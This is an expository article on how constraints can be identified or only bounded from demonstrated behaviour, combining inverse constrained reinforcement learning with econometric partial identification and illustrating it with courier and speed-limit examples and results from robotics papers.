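# Which Human Constraints Can Be Identified from Observed Behaviour, and Which Can Only Be Bounded

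## What does it mean to identify a constraint from behaviour?

People act within limits that an observer cannot see. A driver holds 50 km/h on an empty road, and a courier walks round a square instead of across it. The reason may be a rule, a weak engine or a gate that the courier never noticed, or the driver may like 50 and the courier may like the walk. Inferring a constraint from behaviour means reasoning back from the actions of such a person (the demonstrator, or in many papers the expert) to the limit that shaped them. Roboticists want to do this so that machines can respect limits nobody has managed to write down. Economists study the more general problem of what data and assumptions together imply about a quantity that nobody observes, which they call identification. Behaviour and the assumptions together often leave many candidate constraints, and the constraint is identified only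 when they leave one.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Inferring a constraint from behaviour requires a model of how constraints produce behaviour. The forward problem is to work out the behaviour from the demonstrator's wants and limits. The demonstrator takes the permitted course of action with the most reward, where a reward is a number for each state and action that represents what the demonstrator wants. The inverse problem is to infer the constraint from the behaviour. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses these two names and distinguishes its task, inferring constraints given the objective, from the older project of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the objective given the constraints. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) also defines inverse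 constraint learning with a reward function that the learner already knows, which is a large and consequential assumption.

Machine-learning work usually writes the forward problem as a constrained Markov decision process, a model of choice one step at a time. It consists of states s, actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after each action, a reward r(s, a), a cost c(s, a), a budget ε for the cost, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. In the version that Yue, Li and Liu (2024) use in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the demonstrator follows the policy with the highest expected discounted reward among those whose expected discounted cost is at most ε. The occupancy measure of a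 policy is the share of discounted time it spends on each pair of state and action:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

At the edge of the square, the courier can cross (reward 10) or walk round (reward 9). Either way the courier is home one step later and stays there, earning nothing more. Let γ be 0.9 and let p be the probability of crossing. The first step carries a tenth of the total discounted weight, so the occupancy measure puts 0.1p on crossing, 0.1(1 − p) on walking round and 0.9 on being at home. Expected reward is 10p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + p, so a courier without constraints always crosses. Now let crossing have a cost of 1 and let the budget be 1/4. Expected cost is p, so p can be at most 1/4, and the best policy is to cross on a quarter of all trips. With a budget of 0, the courier never crosses.

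The occupancy measure isn't needed for so small a case, but it is useful in larger ones because expected reward and expected cost are both weighted averages under it. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the constraint is linear in the occupancy measure but not in the policy, so each budget cuts the space of possible behaviours with a flat plane.

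### Kinds of constraint

The courier with a budget of 0 faces a hard constraint. Since costs are never negative, no step may cost anything, so the constraint amounts to a forbidden set, the states or actions that the demonstrator may never enter or take. The courier with a budget of 1/4 faces a cumulative constraint, which the machine-learning papers also call soft. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common forms of constraint in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, including a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state and a limit that applies at every step but changes over time, as a speed limit does along a road. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives a minimum distance to obstacles as a typical every-step limit, which must hold however random events turn out.

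The same record of behaviour supports different conclusions under each type of constraint. If the constraint is hard, a single visit by a demonstrator who obeys it shows that a state is permitted. If it is cumulative, a visit does not show that the state has zero cost, as with the courier who crosses on a quarter of trips. Liu and colleagues point out that a soft constraint can even permit steps whose cost is far above the whole budget, provided they are rare enough.

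A constraint also differs from a penalty because it holds however large the reward for violating it. Liu and colleagues show this with a shortest-path problem whose two routes have rewards of 10 and 9, like the courier's. Suppose the courier always walks round. Crossing may be banned, or it may carry a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short route's reward to 8.5. We can't tell which from these trips alone. If roadworks then lower the long route's reward to 8, a courier under a ban still walks round, but one who faces only the penalty crosses.

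So far a constraint has been anything that makes an action unavailable, which covers several different things. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a generic model of cars with speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car on a particular road never exceeds 100 km/h, because of the speed limit, and never accelerates above 4 m/s², because of its engine. They treat both as constraints, which is reasonable if the aim is to predict what this car will do. Chou and colleagues instead assume that the observer already knows the dynamics and the control limits, and must find only the forbidden set. An option can also be unavailable because the shop was out of stock or because the person never thought of it. Economists discuss these cases as unobserved choice sets.

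A rule, a physical limit and not knowing about an option can all produce the same behaviour, but different changes remove each constraint. A driver held back by a speed limit will go faster if the limit is repealed, while a driver held back by a weak engine will go faster only with a better engine. A courier who doesn't know about a gate needs only a map. Anyone who wants to apply the inferred constraint to a different agent, with a different engine and a better map, therefore has reason to find out which kind it is.

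### The vocabulary of identification

The terms for stating such problems exactly come from econometrics. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of more than two dozen senses of "identification", distinguishes the unknown to be learned, the model (the assumptions), and everything that could be learned from unlimited data of the available kind. Two values of the unknown are observationally equivalent if, under the model, both are compatible with the same unlimited data. The unknown is point-identified if no two different values are observationally equivalent. The identified set contains every value observationally equivalent to the true one, so under point identification it has a single member. At the opposite extreme, all the values the model allows are observationally equivalent, and the data do not narrow them down.

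Lewbel illustrates the middle ground with household budgets. Suppose surveys record only the share of spending that goes on food, and we want the average share that goes on clothing. If food takes 30 per cent on average, clothing takes between 0 and 70 per cent, since shares are nonnegative and add up to one. These bounds are sharp, meaning that nobody can tighten them without more kinds of data or stronger assumptions. "Between 0 and 80 per cent" would also be true, but it doesn't use all the available information. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, calls a wider set like this an outer region, and grants that it may still be good enough for a coarse question.

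Some failures of point identification do not matter. No record of trips could distinguish a courier for whom crossing has a cost of 1 within a budget of 1/4 from one for whom it has a cost of 4 within a budget of 1. Both descriptions permit the same policies, so Lewbel would call the choice between them a normalisation. The ban and the charge of 1.5 were also observationally equivalent on the original trips, but the difference between them matters because the ban rules out policies that the charge permits.

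Identification concerns what unlimited data would show. Estimation error is a separate problem, and Lewbel puts identification logically before it. A survey of two hundred households might put the food share at 33 per cent when it is really 30, which would make the upper bound on clothing wrong by three points. A bigger survey can correct that error, but the clothing share could still be anywhere from 0 to 70 per cent. Yue and colleagues address both problems by estimating a set of feasible constraints instead of trying to find the one true constraint. They prove that each cost function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set whose error is at most the sum of two terms. One term comes from errors in estimating how actions change the state, and the other from errors in estimating how much more reward the demonstrator could have had by acting differently. Both terms shrink to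 zero as the estimates improve, but the result is still a set of constraints rather than a single one.

The "feasible set" of Yue and colleagues contains only the cost functions that forbid no more than the behaviour requires, so despite its name it is narrower than the identified set. This adds a strong assumption, since real rules often forbid things that nobody was going to do anyway.

### Two literatures

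Inverse reinforcement learning goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which objectives a given control law optimises. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, applied the question to Markov decision processes and found that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal. Constraint learning grew out of this work as researchers found that some requirements, such as not hitting pedestrians, are hard to express well in a reward function. Chou and colleagues looked for the forbidden regions crossed by routes that would have scored better on the task objective, and Scobee and Sastry looked for the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data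 via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, describe two traditions. Constrained inverse optimal control works from the mathematical conditions for an optimum and usually requires known dynamics. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning can handle unknown dynamics but offers few guarantees that the constraint it recovers is accurate.

The work on bounds is older. Lewbel traces the first example to Ragnar Frisch in 1934, on regression with badly measured variables, and Molinari credits Jacob Marschak and William Andrews, in 1944, with the first bounds based on economic reasoning. Charles Manski developed the systematic programme from 1989 onwards. Its distinctive feature was to ask in each case which values the data and the stated assumptions leave open, rather than treat a set of possible values as a failed attempt to find a single one. Some of this has reached machine learning.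 *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses the terms partial identifiability and feasible sets. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how ambiguous a reward remains under the standard models of behaviour, but leave environments with constraints for later work.

### A driver and a speed limit

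Suppose a driver wants to travel at speed b on a road with speed limit L. The driver's actual speed is the lower of the two, x = min(b, L). An observer sees x = 50 and wants to know L.

If the observer knows that b is 70, L must be exactly 50, because within this model only a limit can explain why the driver goes 20 km/h slower than desired. If the observer knows that b is 50, a limit of 50, 60 or 130 would produce the same drive, so the observer can conclude only that L is 50 or more. If the observer knows nothing about b, the pairs that fit are those with b = 50 and L at least 50, and those with L = 50 and b at least 50. For example, a driver who wants 70 under a limit of 50 is observationally equivalent to one who wants 50 under a limit of 70. The observer can again conclude only that L is 50 or more, and this bound is sharp because every limit from 50 upwards fits the behaviour for some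 desired speed.

A distinction from constrained optimisation explains the pattern. A constraint binds if the demonstrator would do better without it, and it is slack if removing it would change nothing. A speed limit of 50 binds for a driver who wants to drive at 70, while a limit of 60 is slack for a driver who wants to drive at 50. A limit of 50 is also slack for that second driver, though this is less obvious because the driver is travelling right at the limit.

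The driver's dissatisfaction can be written as (x − b)²/2 and the constraint as x − L ≤ 0, where x is the driver's actual speed, b the speed they want and L the limit. At the optimum there is a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the rate at which dissatisfaction would fall if the limit rose slightly. Setting the derivative of (x − b)²/2 + λ(x − L) with respect to x to zero gives λ = b − x. Complementary slackness, which Zhang and colleagues use in its general form, requires the multiplier times the constraint to equal zero, here λ(x − L) = 0. For the driver who wants 70 but drives at 50, λ is 20, so x − L must be zero and L is 50. For the driver who wants 50 and drives at 50, λ is zero, so the condition holds for any L, and the constraint x ≤ L implies only that L is at least 50. An observer can therefore locate a constraint exactly if they can tell that it binds, but can learn only that a slack constraint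 lies no lower than the behaviour.

The observer can conclude that L is exactly 50 without knowing the exact value of b, as long as they know that the driver would have liked to go even slightly faster than 50. Knowing b does not always identify L, however. If b is 70 and the true limit is 80 or 90, the driver travels at 70 in both cases, and L is only bounded from below. Lewbel's strict definition requires that no two possible values be equivalent, so L is not point-identified even with b known, though the particular value 50 is. The model can also fail. If the observer is sure that b is 50 and the driver does 60, no limit fits and at least one assumption must be wrong.

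These conclusions hold even if the speed gun is noisy. If its errors average out to zero, we can estimate x as precisely as we like by averaging enough readings. If we know b is 70, more readings give a more precise estimate of L, but if we know b is 50, they only make the lower bound on L more precise and never provide an upper bound.

An observer can identify L as exactly 50 without knowing which constraint sets it. If the car cannot go faster than 50 and the speed limit is 80, a driver who wants to go 70 will drive at 50. The observer has identified the lower of the two limits, but has learned about the law only that it allows 50.

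In the driver's case, the constraint could be identified exactly because of what the observer knew about b. In constraint learning, the reward plays the role of b. Liu and colleagues note that different combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so researchers "striving for identifiability" simplify the problem by taking the reward as given. In econometrics, Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl warned in 1950 against "the temptation to specify models in such a way as to produce identifiability" (quoted in Molinari). Whether their warning applies depends on the grounds for assuming a particular reward. A roboticist who sets the task and asks for the quickest safe route has good grounds for thinking that the demonstrator wanted to be quick, but someone watching strangers on a public road has much weaker grounds.

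Molinari advises starting from the data with as few assumptions as possible, then adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how each changes the set of possible values. For the driver, the initial set is every L of at least 50. Assuming that b is exactly 50 does not change that set. Assuming instead that b is above 50 narrows it to the single value 50, without any new observations of the road.

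## If the person's goals are known, how much of a forbidden region can be proved?

If an observer knows that a driver wants to go faster than 50 but sees the driver stay at 50, the observer can infer that the limit is 50. Similar reasoning applies to a forbidden region on a map. If a courier is known to want the shortest walk but goes round part of a square, something must rule out every shorter walk. Locating the obstacle on those walks is harder, and how precisely the observer can do so determines how much of the region they can prove is forbidden.

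### Cheaper paths as evidence

Chou and colleagues built their 2018 method on this reasoning. Like most roboticists, they write the reward with its sign reversed, as a cost to minimise, such as distance or time. (This is different from the budgeted cost in a constrained Markov decision process.) The observer knows this cost, the dynamics, the limits on the controls, and the start and goal of each trip. The demonstrator takes the lowest-cost path that obeys every constraint. If a physically possible path with the same start and goal has a lower cost, the demonstrator would have taken it if it were permitted, so every such path must enter the forbidden set somewhere.

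Suppose the courier crosses a strip of paving with two rows of three cells, and can step to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. A straight step is 1 unit long and a diagonal step about 1.41. The courier goes from the lower left cell to the lower right cell through the upper middle cell, a walk of 2.83 units. The only shorter walk is the straight one along the lower row, which is 2 units long, so it must contain a forbidden cell. Its two end cells are safe, because the courier used them, so the lower middle cell is forbidden. The upper corners could be safe or forbidden, since the courier did not visit them and no shorter walk runs through them.

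On a real robot, a trajectory is a long list of positions and controls, and infinitely many others may serve the person's goals better than the demonstration. Chou and colleagues sample these better trajectories with a procedure called hit-and-run. Starting from the demonstration, it picks a random direction in the space of trajectories and finds how far it can move that way while the trajectory stays feasible and better than the demonstration. It then jumps to a random point on that stretch and repeats. In the long run, the samples spread evenly over the set of better trajectories.

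The observer then looks for forbidden sets that fit. Divide the space into cells z, and let O(z) be 1 if a cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The evidence becomes two kinds of condition:

for each demonstration: the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits = 0

for each cheaper trajectory: the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits ≥ 1

Any assignment of zeros and ones that meets all these conditions is a candidate for the forbidden set. Finding one is an integer feasibility problem, which standard solvers can handle.

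A single candidate doesn't prove that a cell is forbidden, because other candidates may fit the evidence as well, and listing them all is usually impractical. Chou and colleagues instead test one cell at a time. They assume that the cell is permitted and run the solver again. If no candidate remains, the assumption contradicts the evidence and the cell is certainly forbidden. The opposite assumption tests whether a cell is certainly permitted. If candidates remain under both assumptions, the cell stays open. On the strip, assuming that the lower middle cell is permitted makes the whole straight walk permitted, which contradicts the evidence. Assuming that the upper middle cell is forbidden contradicts the courier's own walk. The upper corners stay open because neither assumption about them contradicts the evidence.

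On a grid, the observer can prove a cell safe only by seeing a demonstration pass through it. Any trajectory that would have met the person's goals better than the demonstration must pass through at least one forbidden cell. This remains true if more cells are forbidden, so the demonstrations are always consistent with every unvisited cell being forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) point out in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations* that the cells are independent, so no finding about one cell can show that another is safe.

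Some trajectories that would serve the person's goals better than the demonstration are far more informative than others. If one passes through ten cells and only its two end cells are known to be safe, it rules out only the 1 in 256 candidates that permit all eight cells in between. If it departs from the demonstration in a single cell, it rules out half the candidates. Chou and colleagues therefore keep most of a demonstration fixed and vary a short piece of it. This works when the objective is a sum over steps, so that improving one piece improves the whole trajectory.

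What the observer proves this way also holds for other trips. In one example in the 2019 paper, a single demonstration was enough to prove that every cell in a row except the leftmost was forbidden. A penalty fitted to the same demonstration explained it equally well, but from a new starting point, the best path under that penalty ran through the forbidden cells.

### Twenty-five cells and four demonstrations

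Chou and colleagues counted the possible forbidden sets on a 5-by-5 grid. The actual forbidden set is U-shaped, the courier can move diagonally, and the demonstrator minimises path length. Before any demonstration, there are 2²⁵ possible sets, about 33.6 million.

| Demonstrations | Cells visited so far | Candidates left by the visits alone | Candidates left when cheaper paths count too |
|---|---|---|---|
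| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

Each newly visited cell halves the number of candidates, so after four demonstrations, with eight cells still unvisited, 2⁸ (256) candidates remain. The better paths the person didn't take reduce these to three. Six of the eight cells are forbidden in all three candidates. At least one of the other two cells must also be forbidden, but it could be either or both.

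The table also shows that the first two trips proved all six cells forbidden and left the same pair unresolved. Each later trip cuts both columns of candidates by a factor of four, which is exactly the reduction that two newly visited cells produce on their own. The third and fourth trips therefore only showed that four more cells were safe.

Observing more trips would not prove that either cell in particular is forbidden. To prove that, the observer needs a trip where some path would have been better for the person's known goals than the one taken, and where that path passes through the cell in question and otherwise only through safe ones. Chou and colleagues report that no such trip exists on this grid.

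A longer strip of paving, with four columns and both middle cells of the lower row closed, shows how that can happen. To get from the lower left to the lower right, the courier walks through the upper row, a distance of 3.83. The straight walk is 3, so at least one of the closed cells must be forbidden. But a walk that enters only one of them is also 3.83. Because it is no shorter, the courier's choice doesn't show whether that walk is allowed. The same is true of every other trip between open cells on this strip.

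Both uncertain cells on the 5 by 5 grid are forbidden, so no demonstrator will ever start a trip from either one. Such a trip would have shown that its starting cell was permitted, and so proved the other forbidden. A demonstrator who cares only about path length can't distinguish the two cells, though one who minimizes something else might.

### The outer shell

Most of a large forbidden region cannot be proved forbidden, even with unlimited demonstrations and a helpful cost function. Chou and colleagues prove this for systems that move in discrete time steps. If the state can change by at most Δx in one step, every state that the observer can prove forbidden lies within Δx of the region's boundary.

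If a trajectory would have met the person's goals better than the one they chose, the observer can infer only that at least one of its states is forbidden. To prove that a particular state is forbidden, the observer must know that all the others on that trajectory are safe, including those just before and after it. These neighbours are at most Δx away, so the forbidden state must be within Δx of the boundary between safe and forbidden states.

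If a round pond with a radius of 10 metres is forbidden to a courier who moves at most 1 metre per time step, the observer can prove at most that a ring 1 metre wide, just inside the pond's edge, is forbidden. That ring is 19 per cent of the pond's area. If the courier moves at most 10 centimetres per step, the ring is 10 centimetres wide and covers 2 per cent. In continuous time the ring shrinks to zero width, and the observer can prove only that the boundary is forbidden.

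A courier who starts outside cannot reach the middle of the pond without first landing in the ring. If the ring is forbidden, the courier behaves the same way whether or not the middle is forbidden too, so the demonstrations cannot show which is true. This gap is harmless for a robot that moves in the same steps, as long as the whole ring is proved forbidden. A robot with a longer stride could jump over the ring and land in the middle, which may be forbidden.

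The shell is an upper limit on what can be proved, and the provable part is often much smaller. Along a long straight edge, a demonstrator who minimises path length never passes up a shorter path with just one point inside the region, so the observer cannot prove that any point in that stretch of the shell is forbidden. The observer also cannot prove that any point is forbidden if the controls allow only one way to get from the start to the goal in the time available, because the demonstrator had no better path to pass up.

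Recording continuous-time trajectories only at intervals makes it possible to learn more than the boundary of the forbidden region, but it weakens the guarantee. A trajectory that serves the person's goals better may cross the forbidden region between two recorded points, and the method may then wrongly mark a safe recorded point as forbidden. The 2019 paper limits how far outside the true region a "certainly" forbidden cell can lie, and this limit depends on the size of the cells and the length of the sampled trajectories. In an experiment with a simple model of a car, the limit was 8.2 units on a map about 8 units wide, so it excluded practically nothing. The method did mark some cells outside the true region as certainly forbidden, but the errors were far smaller than the limit allowed.

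### What a known shape adds

The observer must prove grid cells forbidden one by one because the cells are independent of one another. If the observer knows something about the region's shape, evidence about one place can show whether other places are forbidden. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2019), in *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, replace the grid with a shape defined by a few unknown numbers, such as a box or a polytope (a region with flat sides). A point is certainly forbidden if it lies inside the shape for every set of numbers that fits the evidence.

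Suppose exactly one unbroken stretch of a street is forbidden. The courier has stood at 2 metres and at 8 metres, but has passed up a path that would have met the courier's goals better. That path visits the points at 4 and 6 metres and otherwise only safe ones. The forbidden stretch must therefore include 4 or 6, and it can't include 2 or 8, so it lies entirely between 2 and 8. Everything below 2 and above 8 is safe, although the courier has never been there. If further trips show that 4 and 6 are both forbidden, then so is everything between them. In more dimensions, if the forbidden region is a box with sides parallel to the axes, any two forbidden points are opposite corners of a smaller box that is entirely forbidden. If the region is any convex shape, everything between a set of forbidden points is also forbidden.

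The observer can now prove at most what the forbidden region's outer shell and shape together imply. If the pond is known to be convex, proving that its outer ring is forbidden also proves that the middle is.

Knowing the shape of the forbidden region also makes larger problems feasible. A box in six dimensions can be described with twelve numbers, while a grid with ten cells along each dimension has a million cells. Chou and colleagues learned such a box for a robot arm that had to keep a cup upright and at a distance from a person. Seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations were enough to recover the box almost completely, and none of the conclusions presented as certain were wrong. For a simulated quadrotor, two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on three rotation speeds exactly.

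The guarantee depends on the assumed shape being right. Chou and colleagues show this with another U-shaped region, which takes three boxes to describe. Their algorithm starts with few boxes and adds one only when no candidate fits the evidence. While it was using two, it classified some safe ground as certainly forbidden. A later demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the error. But the observer could then prove less of the region forbidden than before, because three boxes can fit the same evidence in more ways than two can.

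An observer cannot tell from the data whether the number of boxes is large enough, since part of the constraint may never have affected any demonstration. An observer who knows some upper limit on the number can use that many boxes and keep the guarantee, but can prove less. The extra certainty comes from prior knowledge of the constraint's shape, which is reasonable to rely on for the tilt of a cup but much less so for the rules of an unfamiliar town.

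### Inference from the conditions for an optimum

Sampling lower-cost trajectories becomes difficult when a robot has many joints or its motion is hard to control. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) avoids this sampling by using the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard conditions that an optimum under constraints must satisfy. The calculation for the driver used two of them, complementary slackness and stationarity (setting the derivative to zero).

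Suppose the courier walks from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in two steps and can choose only the height y of the midpoint (1, y). The courier minimises the sum of the squared step lengths, 2 + 2y². A wall of unknown height h requires y ≥ h. The two conditions give 4y − λ = 0 and λ(h − y) = 0, where λ is the wall's multiplier. If the courier's midpoint is at height 1, λ is 4, so the wall binds and h is exactly 1. If the midpoint is at height 0, λ is 0 and the wall could be at any height of 0 or below, or absent, because a slack constraint does not affect the walk. As with the car that could not go faster than 50, the observer must also know every other constraint, or the multiplier could belong to one of those instead.

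For a full trajectory, Chou and colleagues write these conditions for every time step and use a solver to search for constraint parameters and multipliers that satisfy them all. They then test points as before, by assuming that a point is safe or forbidden and checking for a contradiction. If the demonstrations satisfy the conditions exactly and the constraint has the assumed form, any point the test classifies is classified correctly.

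The conditions establish only that the path is locally optimal, meaning that no small change would improve it, which is weaker than assuming that the demonstrator found the best path of all. A midpoint at height 1 is locally optimal whether there is a solid wall beneath it or only a rope stretched at that height. If the path is the best of all, midpoints at heights 0 and 0.5 must also be forbidden, because they would be better. Chou and colleagues prove that, in general, local optimality can never prove more of the region forbidden than global optimality together with all the better trajectories. In one of their examples, the global assumption proves a sizeable area forbidden, while the local one proves an area of zero, since a line without thickness is enough to explain the demonstrated behaviour. In another, the region is known to be a box, and this allows both assumptions to recover it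 completely.

Local optimality is easier to satisfy than global optimality. Someone who walks round the longer side of a pond, and takes the shortest path on that side, is locally optimal. An observer who assumed global optimality would wrongly conclude that the shorter side was blocked.

In practice the local method can also recover more than the sampling method, because nobody can sample every trajectory that would have met the person's goals better than the demonstrated ones. Chou and colleagues tested the local method on a robot bartender with 15 unknown constraint parameters, including the edges of the bar and how close the arm could come to a customer. A person gave five demonstrations in virtual reality. The demonstrations were only roughly optimal, so the guarantee did not apply, but the local method still recovered the true safe and forbidden sets. The sampling method failed to identify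 the bar top and the cabinet as forbidden.

The observer doesn't need to know the cost exactly, either. As with the driver, it can be enough to know which way the preference runs. In one test the cost had 20 unknown weights, all known to be positive, so every possible demonstrator disliked distance, and the method recovered the whole forbidden region. In another test the cost had only two unknown weights, but they could be negative. A demonstrator with negative weights would want a long path, so the detours could be explained without an obstacle, and the method could not prove that any region was forbidden.

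### Counterfactual trajectories from a learned model

The methods so far need either equations for the dynamics or a simulator. In October 2026 Zhang and colleagues dropped this requirement by learning the dynamics from the demonstrations, but they still assume a known reward.

When the form of the constraint was also known, only one number had to be recovered, and each simulated robot provided one demonstration. For a quadcopter avoiding a sphere, the estimate of the squared radius was exactly right, at 64. A running robot and a four-legged robot each had to stay to the right of −3. The estimated limit was −2.98 for the running robot and −2.05 for the four-legged robot, whose demonstration satisfied the optimality conditions less well. The estimate for the four-legged robot wrongly forbids almost a metre of permitted ground.

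If the form of the constraint is unknown, a neural network can represent it by giving each state a score, where a score above zero means forbidden. Zhang and colleagues call their training method Counterfactual KKT because it combines the optimality conditions with imagined alternatives to the demonstrations. They take 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration, randomly change the actions to create 64 variants, and use the learned dynamics to predict where each would lead. They then train the network to give high scores to the variants that would have earned more reward than the demonstrator's own actions.

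A variant might do better for 24 steps but leave the robot in a bad position. Zhang and colleagues therefore add an estimate of the reward still to come from the final state. They prove that if the demonstration is globally optimal and both the dynamics and this estimate are exact, every variant that does better must break the constraint at some step. This applies the 2018 inference to short pieces of a trajectory.

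The inference is no longer certain when the models are learned. Zhang and colleagues measured how often it fails by checking the selected variants against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. In three tasks, every selected variant broke the constraint. In the other two, 95 and 92 per cent did, and the rest were permitted paths wrongly inferred to be forbidden.

The main comparison was with ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from a fixed set of recordings but needs some that may violate the constraint. In four mazes, Zhang and colleagues measured the area shared by the learned and true forbidden regions as a fraction of the area covered by either. The average was 0.71 for Counterfactual KKT and 0.43 for ICSDICE. For every method, they counted the highest-scoring 15 per cent of the maze as forbidden, so these figures measure how well a method ranks places, not whether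 it puts the boundary in the right position.

The robot tasks also test the boundary, because the zero score determines which recorded moves a new controller may learn from. The controllers trained with Counterfactual KKT broke the true constraint less often in all five tasks. Violations fell from 87.5 to 2.8 steps per thousand in the best case and from 83 to 54.3 in the worst.

Zhang and colleagues also trained the network on each kind of evidence separately. With the optimality conditions alone, it was usually too permissive. In one task it admitted 99 per cent of the test moves, although only 77 per cent were permitted. In four of the five tasks it was little better than chance at telling forbidden states from permitted ones, as one would expect if slack constraints leave no trace. With the counterfactuals alone, it ranked states well but rejected every test move in every task, because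 it had not been trained to treat the demonstrations as safe. On average, training on both kinds of evidence came closest to the true share of permitted moves.

The neural version loses most of what made the earlier results proofs. The 2018 method covers every forbidden set that fits and reports only what they have in common. Training a network produces a single constraint, which labels every state forbidden or permitted and leaves none undetermined. The network is also trained on the average score along a variant, although the theorem implies only that at least one step breaks the constraint. In one task, a quarter of the states on the selected variants were permitted.

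The optimality conditions are also approximate. The exact conditions link each time step to the next, but training broke down in two of the tasks when Zhang and colleagues imposed them in full. They therefore treat each step separately and calculate the multiplier from the network's score instead of solving for it. They bound how far errors in the learned dynamics can shift the answer, but only for small errors and constraints whose form is known in advance.

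The method also depends on the slope of the reward, meaning how the reward responds to small changes in state and action. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward in the running robot's task with a network trained to predict its values, violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per thousand. When they trained the network to match the slopes too, violations fell to 51.1. An observer who can predict a demonstrator's reward may still not know which way the demonstrator would have liked to move, and inferring a binding constraint requires knowing that direction.

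## When do demonstrations determine a constraint exactly?

Demonstrations of a different task often reveal parts of a constraint that repeats of the same task seldom would. On the strip of paving with two rows of three cells, the courier's detour proved that the lower middle cell was forbidden but did not show whether the upper corners were permitted. If the courier later walks along the whole upper row, the corners must be permitted too, and the status of every cell is known. The inference works because the same constraint applies on both trips. Demonstrations of sufficiently varied tasks can determine a constraint exactly, although "exactly" must be interpreted with care.

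### Why a single task forbids too much

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) begins with the example of a friend in your kitchen, who will avoid breaking plates whether you ask for toast or for clean dishes. The paper assumes that the observer knows the reward for each task, and that the dynamics and the constraint are the same across tasks.

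With only one task, a learning algorithm tends to return a constraint that forbids whatever the demonstrator did not do. The algorithm compares the states its own policy visits with the states the demonstrator visited, and attributes the difference to the constraint. Many algorithms also reward randomness (entropy regularisation), so the policy sometimes reaches every state it can. The demonstrator, heading for a goal, reaches only a few, so forbidding all the others perfectly separates the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. On the strip, a constraint learned from the courier's first trip alone would forbid the upper corners, and a robot that obeyed it could never deliver anything there.

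The problem arises from comparing a policy that varies its actions with a demonstrator who does not. A soft-optimal demonstrator would vary theirs too, taking better actions more often but every permitted action sometimes. With unlimited data, the actions this demonstrator never took would be very nearly the forbidden ones. For more purposeful demonstrators, identifying the constraint requires varying the task. A new reward leads them to new states, and because the constraint is the same for every task, any state they enter while obeying it on one task is permitted on all of them.

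### A game between policies and a constraint

Kim and colleagues look for the shared constraint by means of a game. There is one policy player for each task and a single constraint player. Costs can be negative, and the budget is 0. The game runs as follows:

1. Discard every candidate constraint that would put one of the demonstrators over the budget.
2. For each task, the policy player finds the policy with the most reward that keeps to the budget under the current constraint.
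3. The constraint player considers all the policies found so far and picks the candidate that charges them the most in total, compared with what it charges the demonstrators. A regularisation term stops this choice from swinging wildly between rounds.
4. Return to step 2. After the last round, keep the constraint that does best on validation data.

In step 2, the policy player maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is over the budget and falls while it is under. Each task has its own λ, because a cost that deters the demonstrator on one task may be too small to deter them on another that offers more reward.

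On the strip, the policy for the first trip initially goes straight along the lower row. The constraint player charges for the lower middle cell, which no demonstrator entered, and in the next round the policy goes around it through the upper row. If the policy also enters the upper corners, a constraint player with data from only the first trip gains by charging for those too. Once the data include the walk along the upper row, step 1 rules out that charge because it would put a demonstrator over the budget.

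Kim and colleagues prove a guarantee for the single-task version, where the cost budget equals the demonstrator's own cost. At least one of the constraints found during learning leads to a policy that earns at least the demonstrator's reward and, after enough rounds, has a true cost at most slightly above the demonstrator's. The demonstrator must be safe but need not be optimal. The guarantee covers only behaviour on the demonstrated task, and the learned constraint may still be wrong.

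The game requires the reward for every task to be known in advance. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) aim to infer the shared constraint and each demonstrator's preferences together.

### The geometric condition

Kim and colleagues give a geometric condition for recovering the constraint itself. An occupancy measure is a point in a space with |S||A| dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. A cumulative constraint divides that space with a flat boundary, and if the constraint binds, the demonstrator's occupancy measure lies on that boundary.

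The possible behaviours can be pictured as a flat shape, with the constraint as a straight line across it. A demonstrator whose reward is highest on the forbidden side stops on the line. Many lines pass through that point, so it doesn't determine the constraint. Another demonstrator, whose reward increases in a different direction, may stop at a different point, and only one line passes through both. The cost vector is perpendicular to that line.

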